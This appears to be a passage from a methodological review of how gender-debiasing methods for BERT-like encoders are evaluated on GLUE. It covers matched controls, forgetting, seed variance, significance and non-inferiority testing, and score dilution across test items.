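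We can't assume that training a model on more Wikipedia text helps. Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, also retrained all of BERT's weights on Wikipedia with CDA, and its perplexity worsened from 5.167 to 5.517. GPT-2's rose from 29.7 to 81.8, a far larger increase than Meade and colleagues found.

### What the BERT-NLI control shows about MABEL

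About 21,500 of MABEL's 134,000 training pairs come from MNLI, and the rest come from SNLI, a similar dataset based on image captions. Comparing MABEL with a model trained on inference data but not debiased helps separate the effect of the data from that of debiasing. He et al. provide such a model, BERT-NLI, which is plain BERT trained on MNLI and SNLI before fine-tuning on each GLUE task.

| Task | BERT (B) | BERT-NLI (C) | MABEL (D) | C − B | D − C |
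|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 56.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 | +2.1 | −0.8 |
| SST-2 | 92.3 | 93.6 | 92.2 | +1.3 | −1.4 |
| MRPC | 85.3 | 85.1 | 85.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| QQP | 90.7 | 90.4 | 91.2 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| MNLI | 84.3 | 83.3 | 84.5 | −1.0 | +1.2 |
| QNLI | 92.2 | 89.0 | 91.6 | −3.2 | +2.6 |
| RTE | 65.0 | 69.0 | 64.3 | +4.0 | −4.7 |
| STS-B | 88.2 | 87.9 | 89.2 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| Average | 81.8 | 82.1 | 82.0 | +0.3 | −0.1 |

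On average, MABEL scores 0.2 higher than BERT but 0.1 lower than the control. These tiny differences support the claim that MABEL preserves GLUE performance, but not the claim that debiasing improved it.

The results on individual tasks suggest that BERT-NLI isn't a well-matched control for MABEL. RTE has the same form as MNLI, and BERT-NLI gained 4 points on it, but MABEL lost 0.7. Debiasing may have removed that benefit, or MABEL may never have had it, since its contrastive loss trains it to match sentences rather than label pairs. BERT-NLI was also trained on the inference task in general, while MABEL used only entailment pairs that mention gender. A closer control would keep MABEL's pairs, contrastive loss and word-prediction term, and drop only the gender-swapped copies and the alignment term.

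SimCSE, a sentence encoder trained with a contrastive loss on ordinary inference pairs, comes closer to that. He et al. used it as a control on the inference test of gender bias, though not on GLUE. BERT correctly answered "neutral" 87.9% of the time, SimCSE 95.1% and MABEL 98.3%. SimCSE therefore achieved about 70% of MABEL's apparent reduction in bias without any gender swapping, so the bias score needs a matched control as much as the GLUE score does.

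### Forgetting, and how GEEP tries to avoid it

Meade and colleagues applied CDA and dropout in a second phase of pretraining, where they trained an already pretrained model further on its word-prediction task, using new text. The loss depends only on that text, so it doesn't penalise changes that damage knowledge the model doesn't need to predict the new text. Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting.

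Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested how debiasing RoBERTa affects its general language understanding. They collected Wikipedia sentences that mention professions and added copies with the gendered words swapped. This produced 6.1 GB of text, compared with the 160 GB in RoBERTa's original training data. Retraining all the weights on this text for 100,000 steps lowered the average on eight GLUE tasks from 86.5 to 80.2.

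Their alternative, GEEP (Gender Equality Prompt), freezes the pretrained model and trains only a new, randomly initialised input vector for each of 303 profession names, using the same text and word-prediction loss. Whenever "nurse" appears, the model uses the new vector instead of the old one. The new vectors contain 303 × 768 = 232,704 trainable numbers, about 0.2% of the model. GEEP's GLUE average was 83.3, halfway between the other two.

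In an appendix, Fatemi and colleagues also repeated both kinds of training on the profession sentences without swapping any gendered words. This gave each method a matched control.

| Training | GLUE without swaps (C) | GLUE with swaps (D) | Effect of extra training (C − 86.5) | Effect of swapping (D − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 81.4 | 80.2 | −5.1 | −1.2 |
| GEEP | 85.1 | 83.3 | −1.4 | −1.8 |

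About four fifths of the damage from retraining the whole model came from long training on a narrow slice of Wikipedia, rather than from the gender swaps. CoLA is the extreme case, falling from 64.1 to 40.2 without swaps and to 38.9 with them. GEEP's advantage also comes entirely from losing less during the extra training, since swapping lowered its scores slightly more than it lowered the fully retrained model's. The control is imperfect because the swapped dataset includes both versions of each sentence. If the number of steps was the same, the control saw each original about twice as often.

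In another control, Fatemi and colleagues added the new profession vectors but trained the whole model. This version scored 80.4, so nearly all of GEEP's advantage comes from the freezing rather than the extra vectors.

GEEP's remaining loss is harder to explain. The GEEP paper attributes it to discarding the old profession vectors and learning new ones from less data. That should affect only sentences that name a profession, because the frozen encoder gives the same vectors as before for any other sentence. Yet the CoLA score fell by 13.6 points. Either many CoLA sentences name professions, or something in the fine-tuning contributed.

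The measured GLUE loss also depends on how long the debiasing run lasts. After 20,000 steps, GEEP's GLUE average was 85.9, a loss of 0.6 points, and its accuracy on Winogender, a pronoun test built around professions, had risen from RoBERTa's 50.9 to 64.3. Another 80,000 steps added 0.2 points on Winogender and lowered the GLUE average by a further 2.6, for a total loss of 3.2.

This helps to reconcile results that otherwise look contradictory. Meade and colleagues found that CDA left RoBERTa almost unharmed, and its average without WNLI even rose by 0.4 points. But their run covered about 1 million sequences of general Wikipedia text, while the one by Fatemi and colleagues covered 25.6 million sequences about professions. When Fatemi and colleagues trained BERT for only 10,000 steps, full retraining lowered its average from 82.0 to 81.3, and GEEP scored 81.6. (Their text gives GEEP 82.8,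 but the eight task scores don't support that.)

### Adapters and the limits of freezing

An adapter is a small network inserted into each layer of a frozen model. Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021), in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, use adapters for debiasing in a method called ADELE. Each adapter computes

Adapter(h, r) = U · g(D · h) + r

Here h is the layer's vector of 768 numbers, the matrix D compresses it to 48, g is a simple nonlinear function, and U expands the result back to 768. The term r carries the layer's own output past the adapter, so the adapter only has to learn a correction. The 12 adapters contain 884,736 weights, and CDA training changes only these. Removing the adapters restores the original BERT exactly, which is not possible with methods that overwrite the weights. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package of fairness methods, includes ADELE.

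Lauscher and colleagues report two GLUE tasks. After debiasing, the STS-B score rose from 88.78 to 88.93 and the MNLI score fell from 84.77 to 84.13. They froze BERT during debiasing, but this protected it only at that stage, because they then fine-tuned all the weights, including the adapters. They also list Webster and colleagues' CDA and dropout models, which scored 85.52 and 86.06 on MNLI. Those models are versions of BERT-large, and the only undebiased model in the comparison is BERT-base, so we can't tell from these scores whether CDA or dropout did any damage.

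They also tried freezing BERT and the debiasing adapters during task training and learning MNLI through a second set of adapters. This kept much more of the debiasing, but accuracy was 81.30, about 3 points lower than with full fine-tuning. They consider that loss acceptable for preserving fairness, but it may come from training through adapters rather than from debiasing. They report no control with task adapters on plain BERT and no debiasing adapters, which would help separate the two effects.

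Freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee that the model behaves as before, because every input still passes through the added parts. Xie and Lukasiewicz trained BERT on one CDA corpus in several ways and tested how often its top ten guesses included the correct fact. On T-REx, a set of facts drawn from Wikipedia, the rate was 56.9% for plain BERT, 53.7% for BERT with all weights retrained, and 51.7% for BERT with adapters. On some other fact sets the debiased models beat the originals, which Xie and Lukasiewicz attribute to the extra Wikipedia training. These are single runs without a control trained on unswapped text, but they give no evidence that adapters protect factual knowledge better than full retraining.

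Retraining every weight does not necessarily harm the model either. *ADEPT* (2022) trains BERT-large with the same debiasing objective in two ways, changing either the whole model or only a "prompt", a set of trainable vectors that accompanies each input. The original model scored 83.1 on MRPC and 69.3 on RTE. The fully retrained model scored 83.6 and 69.0, and the prompt version did about a point better on both. Context-Debias, which also changes the whole model, scored 70.3 and 61.0. The objective and the amount of training seem to matter at least as much as whether the original weights are frozen.

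### One recipe or a search

Even with the right control, the result depends on how researchers fine-tune the models. He et al. and Meade et al. each used one fixed recipe for every encoder. Fatemi et al. searched over learning rates for each task. They ran every setting with five random seeds and reported the one with the best average score on the development set.

These choices can shift scores by more than debiasing does. RoBERTa without debiasing scored 64.1 on CoLA and 78.4 on RTE in the comparison by Fatemi and colleagues, but only 57.6 and 71.2 in the one by Meade and colleagues. The hyperparameter search probably accounts for part of the difference. Comparing a baseline score from the first paper with a debiased score from the second would show a loss of about 7 points on each task even if debiasing had no effect.

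Reporting the best setting on the development set inflates the score, because the winner is partly the setting that was luckiest on those examples. Suppose k settings are equally good, with a true score of μ, and single runs vary around it with a standard deviation of s. If the researcher averages n runs per setting, the expected score of the winner is roughly

μ + c × s/√n

where c is about 0.85 for three settings and 1.16 for five. With s = 2 points and five runs per setting, the best of five settings will look about 1.0 point better than it is. With one run per setting, the inflation is 2.3 points.

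If both models get the same search, most of the gain from picking the best run cancels out. It doesn't cancel when one model gets a search and the other a single default run, or when one model's scores are much noisier, because picking the best run raises noisier scores more. For ADELE, the researchers chose between two, three and four training epochs using the same development sets on which they reported scores. The 0.15-point gain on STS-B is small enough that this choice could have produced it.

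Tuning can also be unequal earlier, when the researcher makes the debiased model. He et al. tried several learning rates, batch sizes and loss weights for MABEL and compared them on StereoSet. MABEL's ICAT, the score that combines bias and language modelling, was 68.6 with the lowest learning rate and 74.0 with the highest. They used Context-Debias as released, and it scored 69.5, so MABEL would have ranked below it with the lowest learning rate. Their GLUE comparison is less open to this problem because they didn't choose MABEL's settings by GLUE score.

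A fixed recipe avoids choosing the best result for each model, but it can favor the base model. Researchers settled on the usual learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ by fine-tuning ordinary BERT, and a debiased encoder may need larger updates or more of them. Suppose the base model scores 66 on RTE at that rate and 64 at 5 × 10⁻⁵, while the debiased model scores 62 and 65. The fixed recipe shows a loss of 4 points, which is what a developer would get by putting the debiased model into an existing system without retuning. Tuning both models shows a loss of only 1 point, which better reflects what the debiased model can do. Testing a few other learning rates would help to interpret ALBERT's collapse to 12.4 on CoLA after dropout, which was measured under a fixed recipe.

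Searching over settings is not necessarily the better test, though, because it tends to select the settings that best repair the encoder. It can therefore hide damage that someone with less data or computing power would notice.

### What a fair run would look like

The following design would avoid most of these problems without needing any new benchmark.

1. Test three models: the base model, the debiased model and a matched control. For CDA, the control trains on the same sentences without swaps, for the same number of steps, with the same weights frozen. For dropout, it trains on the same text with the usual dropout rate. A projection method involves no extra training, so a suitable control removes the same number of random directions.
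2. Choose the debiasing settings without looking at GLUE. Xie and Lukasiewicz did this by using the word-prediction loss on held-out text. If the method involves long training, report GLUE at several points along the way.
3. Fine-tune all three models with the same short list of learning rates, the same numbers of epochs and the same seeds.
4. Pick each model's learning rate on examples held out from the training set, and use the development set only for the final score. On tasks as small as RTE, cross-validation within the training set would waste less data.
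5. Report the fixed-recipe score next to the tuned one.
6. For every task, give C − B and D − C as well as their sum, and run the bias tests on the control too.

With eight tasks, three learning rates and five seeds, this comes to 360 fine-tuning runs. That is feasible for an encoder of BERT's size, and half of the runs would be on tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples.

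## Telling a real loss from random variation

Even in a well-matched comparison, the debiased encoder might score 1.5 points below the control on RTE purely by chance. If the researcher repeated the experiment, the loss might be 4 points, or it might turn into a gain. The score can change for at least four reasons that have nothing to do with what debiasing does on average:

- The test items. A development set is a sample, and a different sample of sentence pairs would give a different score.
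- The fine-tuning seed. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. In fine-tuning, it determines the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples.
- The debiasing seed. In CDA or dropout, it affects the order of the extra training text and which signals the network switches off. Projection methods have less randomness of this kind.
- The pretraining run. Most results for BERT-base come from a single set of weights that Google released in 2018, and pretraining again with another seed would give a somewhat different encoder.

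Averaging over more fine-tuning runs reduces the effect of the fine-tuning seed but not of the other three.

### Error from the test items

If a model has a true accuracy of p, its score on n randomly chosen items has a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For RTE, with 277 items and an accuracy of 65%, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35/277), or 2.9 points. The same model could score 60 on one set of 277 items and 70 on another. The difference between two such models, each tested on its own sample, has a standard error of about 4 points. On MNLI's 19,647 development items, with an accuracy of 84%, the standard errors are 0.26 points for one model and 0.37 for the difference. A loss of 1 point is therefore well within random variation on RTE, but it is almost three standard errors on MNLI.

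These figures are too pessimistic for a preservation check, because the base and debiased models answer the same items. An item that both get right, or both get wrong, tells us nothing about the difference between them. Let b be the number of items that only the base model gets right and c the number that only the debiased model gets right. The loss is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

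McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe as the standard test for this situation, uses the same two counts:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The table shows two invented results on RTE. In both, the debiased model answers 11 fewer items correctly, but the two models disagree much more often in one result than in the other.

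| | 31 disagreements | 71 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Only the base model is right (b) | 21 | 41 |
| Only the debiased model is right (c) | 10 | 30 |
| Loss | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Standard error | 2.0 points | 3.0 points |
| χ² | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| p-value | 0.048 | 0.19 |

Published scores give only b − c, so readers usually can't run this test, but they can sometimes bound the result. Context-Debias's 22-item loss on RTE would be significant if the two models disagreed on fewer than 126 items. Two unrelated models with those accuracies would disagree on about 133 items, and two versions of BERT should disagree on far fewer. The choice of test items therefore probably doesn't explain the loss, though an unlucky fine-tuning seed might.

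McNemar's test compares counts of right answers, so it doesn't apply to CoLA's Matthews correlation or to F1, but a paired bootstrap works for both. The researcher draws n items at random from the n-item development set, allowing repeats, and computes both models' scores on them. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the score differences form a 95% confidence interval for the loss.

Bootstrapping the difference between the base and debiased models' scores is better than checking whether the scores' separate intervals overlap. Drechsel and Herbold report bootstrap intervals in their detailed results, but checking such intervals for overlap is too strict a test of a difference, which makes real losses easier to miss in a preservation check. If both scores have a standard error of 1 point, the intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by 3.9 points. A difference of 2.8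 points is enough in an ordinary unpaired test, and a smaller one is usually enough in a paired test.

### How small a loss GLUE can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. For GLUE's test sets, Card and colleagues estimated the smallest difference that a comparison with the best systems of May 2020 would detect 80% of the time. The last column of the table rescales their estimates to the development sets, using the rule that random error shrinks with the square root of the number of items.

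| Task | Test items | Detectable difference | Development items | Detectable difference, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.3 | 71 | 7.6 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.6 | 408 | 3.3 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 | 872 | 1.5 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.2 | 277 | 4.0 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.6 | 5,463 | 0.6 |
| MNLI (one half) | 9,796 | 0.7 | 9,815 | 0.7 |

Even the rescaled figures are optimistic for BERT-base, because Card and colleagues assumed systems with accuracies above 90%, which agree on most answers. If BERT-base and its debiased version disagree on 15% of RTE items, the detectable difference is 2.8 × √(0.15/277), or 6.5 points. At that rate, McNemar's test would detect a real loss of 2 points only about 14% of the time.

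Low power also tends to exaggerate the losses that reach significance, because on a small test set only a large observed difference can be significant. A significant 7-point loss on RTE is therefore good evidence of some loss, but the true loss may well be smaller.

Card and colleagues were concerned with researchers who want to show an improvement, which low power makes harder. But researchers who want to show that debiasing did no harm have an incentive to use a weak test, because it is less likely to detect a real loss.

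### Fine-tuning seeds

The best-known measurements of seed variation are in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020). Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times across four GLUE tasks, changing only the random seeds. One seed set the output layer's starting weights, and another set the order of the training data. They tried every combination of 25 values for each seed on the three small tasks, and 15 for each on SST-2. The output layer contains only 0.0006% of the model's weights, but its starting values affected scores about as much as the data order did. The best RTE run scored 77.3, about 7 points above earlier published results for the same model.

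Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, looked for the cause, using 25 seeds per task. The table gives the standard deviation, in points, of the scores in both papers.

| Task | Dodge and colleagues, usual recipe | Mosbach and colleagues, usual recipe | Mosbach and colleagues, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| MRPC | 6.1 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
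| CoLA | 10.1 | 25.6 | 1.8 |
| SST-2 | 0.3 | not tested | not tested |

Much of the variation comes from failed runs, in which the model ends up no better than one that always gives the most common answer. Mosbach and colleagues found that in these runs the gradients almost vanish in the lower layers, so most of the network hardly learns. Nearly all of the extra instability from small training sets, which had often been blamed for such failures, disappeared when they trained on only 1,000 examples for as many updates as the full dataset would have given. They recommend training for 20 epochs instead of 3 and turning on a standard correction that keeps the first updates small. The drawback for a preservation check is that longer fine-tuning also gives a damaged encoder more opportunity to recover.

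These results don't apply directly to BERT-base, the model in most debiasing comparisons, since Mosbach and colleagues saw no such instability with it. They did see failed runs with the large versions of RoBERTa and ALBERT. A debiased encoder might also have more failed runs than the original model. That would be a real harm from debiasing, but an average score is a poor measure of it, so researchers should report the number of failed runs separately.

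In the survey by Meade and colleagues, ALBERT's mean CoLA score over three runs fell from 55.5 to 12.4 after dropout, a result that shows why individual scores are useful. A failed CoLA run scores about 0. If two of the three runs had failed and the third had been normal, the mean would have been about 18, still above 12.4. So even if two runs failed completely, the third must have scored well below the base model's average.

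Three runs are also too few for precise estimates. BERT-large's RTE scores still had a standard deviation of 2.7 points after the longer training. With that much variation, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of 2.2 points. Using the same seeds for both models may help, since Dodge and colleagues found that some starting weights did well on all four tasks, but it isn't clear that a good seed for the base model remains good after debiasing.

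### Debiasing seeds and pretraining runs

Many fine-tuning runs of one debiased model measure that model precisely, but they can't show whether the debiasing method would do as well with another seed. If a researcher debiases the encoder D times and fine-tunes each version F times, the average score has a standard error of

SE = √(s_d²/D + s_f²/(D × F))

where s_d is the standard deviation due to debiasing seeds and s_f the one due to fine-tuning seeds. Suppose s_d is 0.5 points, s_f is 1 point and there is time for 20 fine-tuning runs. Spending all 20 on one debiased model gives a standard error of 0.55. Debiasing five times and fine-tuning each version four times gives 0.32, and debiasing 20 times with one run each gives 0.25. When debiasing is cheap, it is better to repeat the whole procedure than just the last step.

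The pretraining run matters when the claim is about BERT-like encoders in general. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT-base 25 times with different starting weights and data orders, and released all 25 models. On most GLUE tasks, Google's original model scores within the range of the 25. On QQP it scores higher than all of them, which may be due to chance or to small differences in training.

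With these models, a researcher can debias all 25 and compare each with its own base model. Sellam and colleagues also provide a statistical method for this, the Multi-Bootstrap. It resamples the pretraining runs and the test items separately, with replacement, and keeps each base model paired with its debiased version, so a weak pretraining run that lowers both scores equally doesn't affect the difference. They used the method to study the effect of CDA on gender bias in coreference, and the same design would suit a preservation check. Pretraining each model took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, but other researchers can now skip that step.

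*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs of text-generating models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was generally consistent across random seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both at the largest size, and both had sudden jumps in training loss. This consistency is reassuring about pretraining, but the models are small by current standards. Scores on the bias tests varied a lot between seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues attributed to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias.

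### Equal accuracy with different answers

Suppose a base model and its debiased version each answer 180 of RTE's 277 items correctly, but each gets 30 items right that the other gets wrong. Their accuracies are identical and McNemar's χ² is 0, yet their results differ on 60 items, more than a fifth of the set. The 30 new errors may matter to someone who replaces a working system with the debiased one, even though 30 old errors are gone.

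Mosbach and colleagues separate two kinds of stability that capture this difference. Write A for the random choices in training and let "correct" be 1 or 0 for each item:

- Stability of the score: Var_A[mean of correct over items]
- Stability per item: mean over items of Var_A[correct]

The first can be close to zero while the second is large, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the mean.

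The models that van der Wal and colleagues studied show how large this effect can be without any debiasing. They measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. On questions with four options and a chance agreement of 25%, two models would therefore choose the same answer about 62% of the time. Fine-tuned BERT models should agree more often than these small models do, because they are right more often.

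Changed answers are evidence about debiasing only when there are more of them than a new seed would produce. A simple check is to fine-tune the base model twice with different seeds, measure how often the two runs disagree, and compare that with how often the base and debiased models disagree. Suppose the two base runs disagree on 11% of answers. If the base and debiased models disagree on 12%, debiasing has changed little beyond the usual noise, whereas 20% would mean it has changed the model's behaviour, even if accuracy is the same.

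### When "no significant difference" means very little

A significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that debiasing makes no difference. If they don't, either there is no difference or the test was too weak to detect one. An experiment with five test items would almost never find a significant loss, so failing to find one would not show that the encoder was undamaged.

*Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* mistakenly relies on nine SST-2 p-values, all above its threshold of 0.01, to conclude that debiasing causes no degradation. The check was otherwise careful, with ten seeds of CDA run on each encoder, separately for "he" and "she", for "his" and "her", and for male and female names.

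For BERT-base debiased on "his" and "her", accuracy was 92.32% before debiasing and averaged 92.07% afterwards, with a standard deviation of 0.31 points across the ten runs. The p-value was 0.027, so the loss would have been significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. A stricter threshold helps researchers who run nine tests avoid false claims of a difference, but it also makes it easier to conclude, as here, that there is no difference.

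The study gives only one base score for each model, so its t-test in effect compares ten debiased runs with a fixed number. The next table gives 95% confidence intervals for three of the nine comparisons, calculated from the published means and standard deviations. One column treats the base score as exact, and the other assumes a single base run varies as much as a single debiased run.

| Model and words | Change | Reported p-value | Interval, base score exact | Interval, base run also varies |
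|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, his/her | −0.25 | 0.027 | −0.5 to 0.0 | −1.0 to +0.5 |
| BERT-large, he/she | −0.20 | 0.806 | −2.0 to +1.6 | −6.1 to +5.7 |
| BERT-large, his/her | +0.67 | 0.013 | +0.3 to +1.0 | −0.6 to +1.9 |

Of the nine comparisons, the one for BERT-large on "he" and "she" has the highest p-value but gives the weakest evidence of preservation, because its scores vary so much that they are compatible with a substantial loss. Their standard deviation is 2.5 points, about five times that of the other two BERT-large experiments. One bad run could explain both the large standard deviation and the high p-value. If one of the ten runs scored about 8 points below the rest, the standard deviation would be about 2.5 points, and the other nine runs would average 93.1%, almost the same as in the other two experiments.

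### Testing for preservation directly

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment isn't meaningfully worse than an existing one. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses a margin m, the smallest loss that would be unacceptable. Let δ be the true change in score after debiasing. The hypotheses are

H₀: δ ≤ −m (debiasing costs at least m points)

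H₁: δ > −m (any loss is smaller than m)

The researcher accepts preservation only if the whole confidence interval lies above −m. A noisy experiment has a wide interval and usually fails, so running a weak test is no longer an advantage. Sellam and colleagues' method needs little change to do this, since they recommend testing the difference against a threshold chosen in advance. They normally set the threshold at 0, but it could be −m.

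For BERT-base on "his" and "her", the result depends on the margin and on how the base run is treated:

| Margin | Base score exact (lower limit −0.47) | Base run also varies (lower limit −0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Preserved, narrowly | Not shown |
| 1 point | Preserved | Preserved, very narrowly |

If we treat the base score as exact, the loss is statistically significant, but there is also evidence that it is below half a point. Both findings can hold because debiasing can cause a real loss that is too small to matter.

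But the base score comes from a single run, so it isn't exact. Nine more fine-tuning runs would have been an easy fix. If the ten base runs had averaged the same 92.32% with the same spread, the interval would have been about −0.5 to 0.0 instead of −1.0 to +0.5.

Neither interval includes the uncertainty from the choice of test sentences. SST-2 has 872 development items, so a change of 0.25 points corresponds to about two sentences. If a base run and a debiased run disagree on 4% of the items, the paired standard error is about 0.7 points, and averaging over ten debiased runs removes only part of that. The data therefore support a conclusion about those 872 sentences, but they probably can't rule out a 1-point loss on film reviews in general.

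### Choosing the margin

Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc (2022), in *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models*, note that there is no consensus on how large a loss to accept after debiasing, and suggest that a small decrease may be acceptable, depending on the task. They write that the GLUE score ideally "should not significantly decline". If that means statistical significance, a noisier experiment would permit a larger loss.

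The best way to set a margin is by how much harm errors would do in a particular use. If a company classifies 100,000 messages a day, losing 1 point of accuracy means about 1,000 more mistakes a day, and the company can judge whether the reduction in bias is worth that. Researchers who release a general-purpose encoder don't know how it will be used, so they need another basis for the margin.

One option is to base the margin for a negligible loss on the gains the field counts as progress. Card and colleagues found that among papers claiming a new best result, the average reported improvement was 0.57 points on SST-2, 0.63 on MRPC and about 1 on MNLI. If a gain of that size is worth publishing, it is hard to argue that an equal loss is negligible. This suggests a margin of around half a point to a point on those tasks.

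Another option is to limit the share of pretraining's benefit that debiasing may remove. On SST-2, BERT scored about 12 points higher than a randomly initialised network, so a 10% limit allows a loss of 1.2 points. On STS-B, the same limit allows a loss of 8.5 points, because the random network learned almost nothing on that task. Few people would say that a model that lost 8 points had preserved its language understanding, so this approach also needs an absolute cap.

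Random variation between seeds is a poor basis for setting the margin of acceptable loss. An average loss affects users even if it is smaller than the variation between runs. A margin based on this variation would also allow larger losses when the training recipe is unstable.

The test set has to be large enough to support the chosen margin. Suppose debiasing does no harm and the two models disagree on 15% of items. To have an 80% chance of showing that any loss is below 1 point, a researcher needs about 11,800 items, before allowing for variation between seeds. MNLI has enough, but RTE has only 277 items, which could support a margin no smaller than 6.5 points. Researchers would often have to report that RTE shows neither damage nor preservation.

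The GLUE average can stay within an acceptable margin even when one task gets much worse, because a loss of 8 points on one of eight tasks lowers the average by only 1 point. Researchers could instead set a margin for each large task and require the encoder to pass on all of them. They could report the small tasks with their intervals but without a pass or fail verdict.

### Gains need the same tests

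Random variation raises scores as often as it lowers them, so an apparent improvement after debiasing needs as much evidence as a loss. The largest gain for BERT among the GLUE averages discussed here comes from Yifei and colleagues. Their method uses a conceptor, a softer version of projection. It shrinks each direction according to how much the vectors of gendered words vary along it, whereas projection removes a direction completely. With their settings, a direction with mean squared value s keeps 1/(1 + s) of its length, which is 10% when s is 9 and 80% when s is 0.25.

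Applying the method to BERT's output raised the GLUE average from 77.74 to 79.51, a gain of 1.77 points over three runs. Yifei and colleagues conclude that the method can retain and even improve useful semantics, but the scores on individual tasks don't support the claim of improvement.

| Tasks | Total change, in points | Contribution to the nine-task average |
|---|---|---|
| WNLI | +11.27 | +1.25 |
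| CoLA, MRPC, RTE and STS-B | +4.72 | +0.52 |
| MNLI, QQP, QNLI and SST-2 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| All nine | +15.90 | +1.77 |

WNLI accounts for 70% of the gain. Its score rose from 43.66 to 54.93, which is eight more correct answers out of 71 and still below the 56.34 scored by always giving the same answer. Nearly all the rest of the gain comes from the four other small tasks. On RTE, for instance, the 1.80-point gain is five more correct answers. Scores barely changed on the four tasks with the most training data, where random error is smallest.

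The gain didn't recur on BERT-large or three GPT models either, where the reported changes ranged from −0.14 to +0.05. The base scores for BERT also match those in the survey by Meade and colleagues to two decimal places, so they probably come from there. If so, the base and debiased runs may differ in more than the debiasing. The large tasks are still fairly good evidence that the conceptor did no harm, at least after fine-tuning.

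Yifei and colleagues also built conceptors into every layer of BERT and trained it further. This version's average fell by only 1.03 points, but that average included a chance gain of 8.45 points on the 71 WNLI items. Without WNLI, the average fell by 2.2 points, more than twice as much, with losses of 8.8 on CoLA and 4.6 on RTE.

In the SST-2 study, BERT-large gained 0.67 points after debiasing on "his" and "her" and 0.59 after debiasing on names. The published means and standard deviations imply p-values of about 0.003 and 0.001, which are lower than the reported 0.013 and 0.011 and below the study's own threshold. But both comparisons use the same single base run, which scored 92.55%. If that run scored half a point below the model's average, both gains would mostly disappear. DistilBERT's jump from 90.48% to 98.06% is almost certainly a misprint for 90.86%, since a gain of more than 7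 points with so little spread would have given a far smaller p-value than the reported 0.033.

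## How much of the benchmarks debiasing can affect

Even a precise measurement can miss a loss if few test items involve anything that debiasing changes. CDA and Context-Debias target words such as "she", "man" and "nurse". If these methods damage only how the encoder handles those words, most GLUE items will be unaffected, and averaging over all items will make the loss look small.

### The dilution formula

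Let p be the share of test items that debiasing affects. For accuracy, or any other score that is a mean over items,

Δ(all) = p · Δ(affected) + (1 − p) · Δ(rest)

Suppose debiasing affects 5% of a benchmark's items, and accuracy falls by 10 points on those items and stays the same on the rest. The overall score falls by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. Most papers would call that negligible, even though the encoder now gets one more in ten of the affected items (sentences about women, for example) wrong.

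Scoring the affected items separately also makes the loss easier to distinguish from chance. Five percent of MNLI's 19,647 development items is 982. If the base and debiased models disagree on 10% of all items and 20% of the affected ones, a 10-point loss on the affected items is 7.2 standard errors, while the resulting half-point loss overall is 2.2. On RTE, 5% is only 14 items, so a 10-point loss is one or two answers, too few to distinguish from chance.

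Dilution is a problem only when the damage is concentrated. Context-Debias did widespread damage to RoBERTa, which showed up clearly on GLUE as a drop of almost 12 points.

### Splitting GLUE by gender and occupation words

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, looked for concentrated damage in GLUE. They applied CDA, dropout and Context-Debias to BERT-base (the version that distinguishes capital letters) and trained it on each of the nine tasks. They then scored the development items that contain female words, male words or occupation words separately, using the word lists from Context-Debias. An item can belong to more than one group. These are their results for CDA, in points:

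| Task | Items | Items with female words | Change, all items | Female words | Male words | Occupation words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 1,043 | 174 | −1.36 | −3.42 | −2.01 | −1.45 |
| MNLI (one half) | 9,832 | 3,467 | −0.55 | −0.90 | −0.71 | −0.63 |
| MRPC | 408 | 101 | −0.96 | −1.28 | −1.31 | −1.03 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 2,149 | −1.13 | −1.42 | −1.19 | −1.27 |
| QQP | 40,430 | 7,415 | −0.21 | −0.69 | −0.32 | −0.25 |
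| RTE | 277 | 113 | −1.16 | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.13 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 187 | −0.11 | −0.81 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| STS-B | 1,500 | 513 | −1.01 | −1.95 | −1.34 | −1.10 |
| WNLI | 71 | 27 | −2.82 | −3.07 | −2.82 | −2.71 |

For all three methods and all nine tasks, the change was worse on items with female words than on the whole set. Averaged over tasks, CDA lost 1.6 points on these items and 1.0 on the whole set, while dropout and Context-Debias each lost about 0.6 and 0.3. A few scores rose overall but fell on these items. Context-Debias, for example, raised SST-2 by 0.22 points overall but lowered it by 0.15 on items with female words. Kaneko and colleagues conclude that the usual evaluation consistently underestimates how much debiasing lowers performance.

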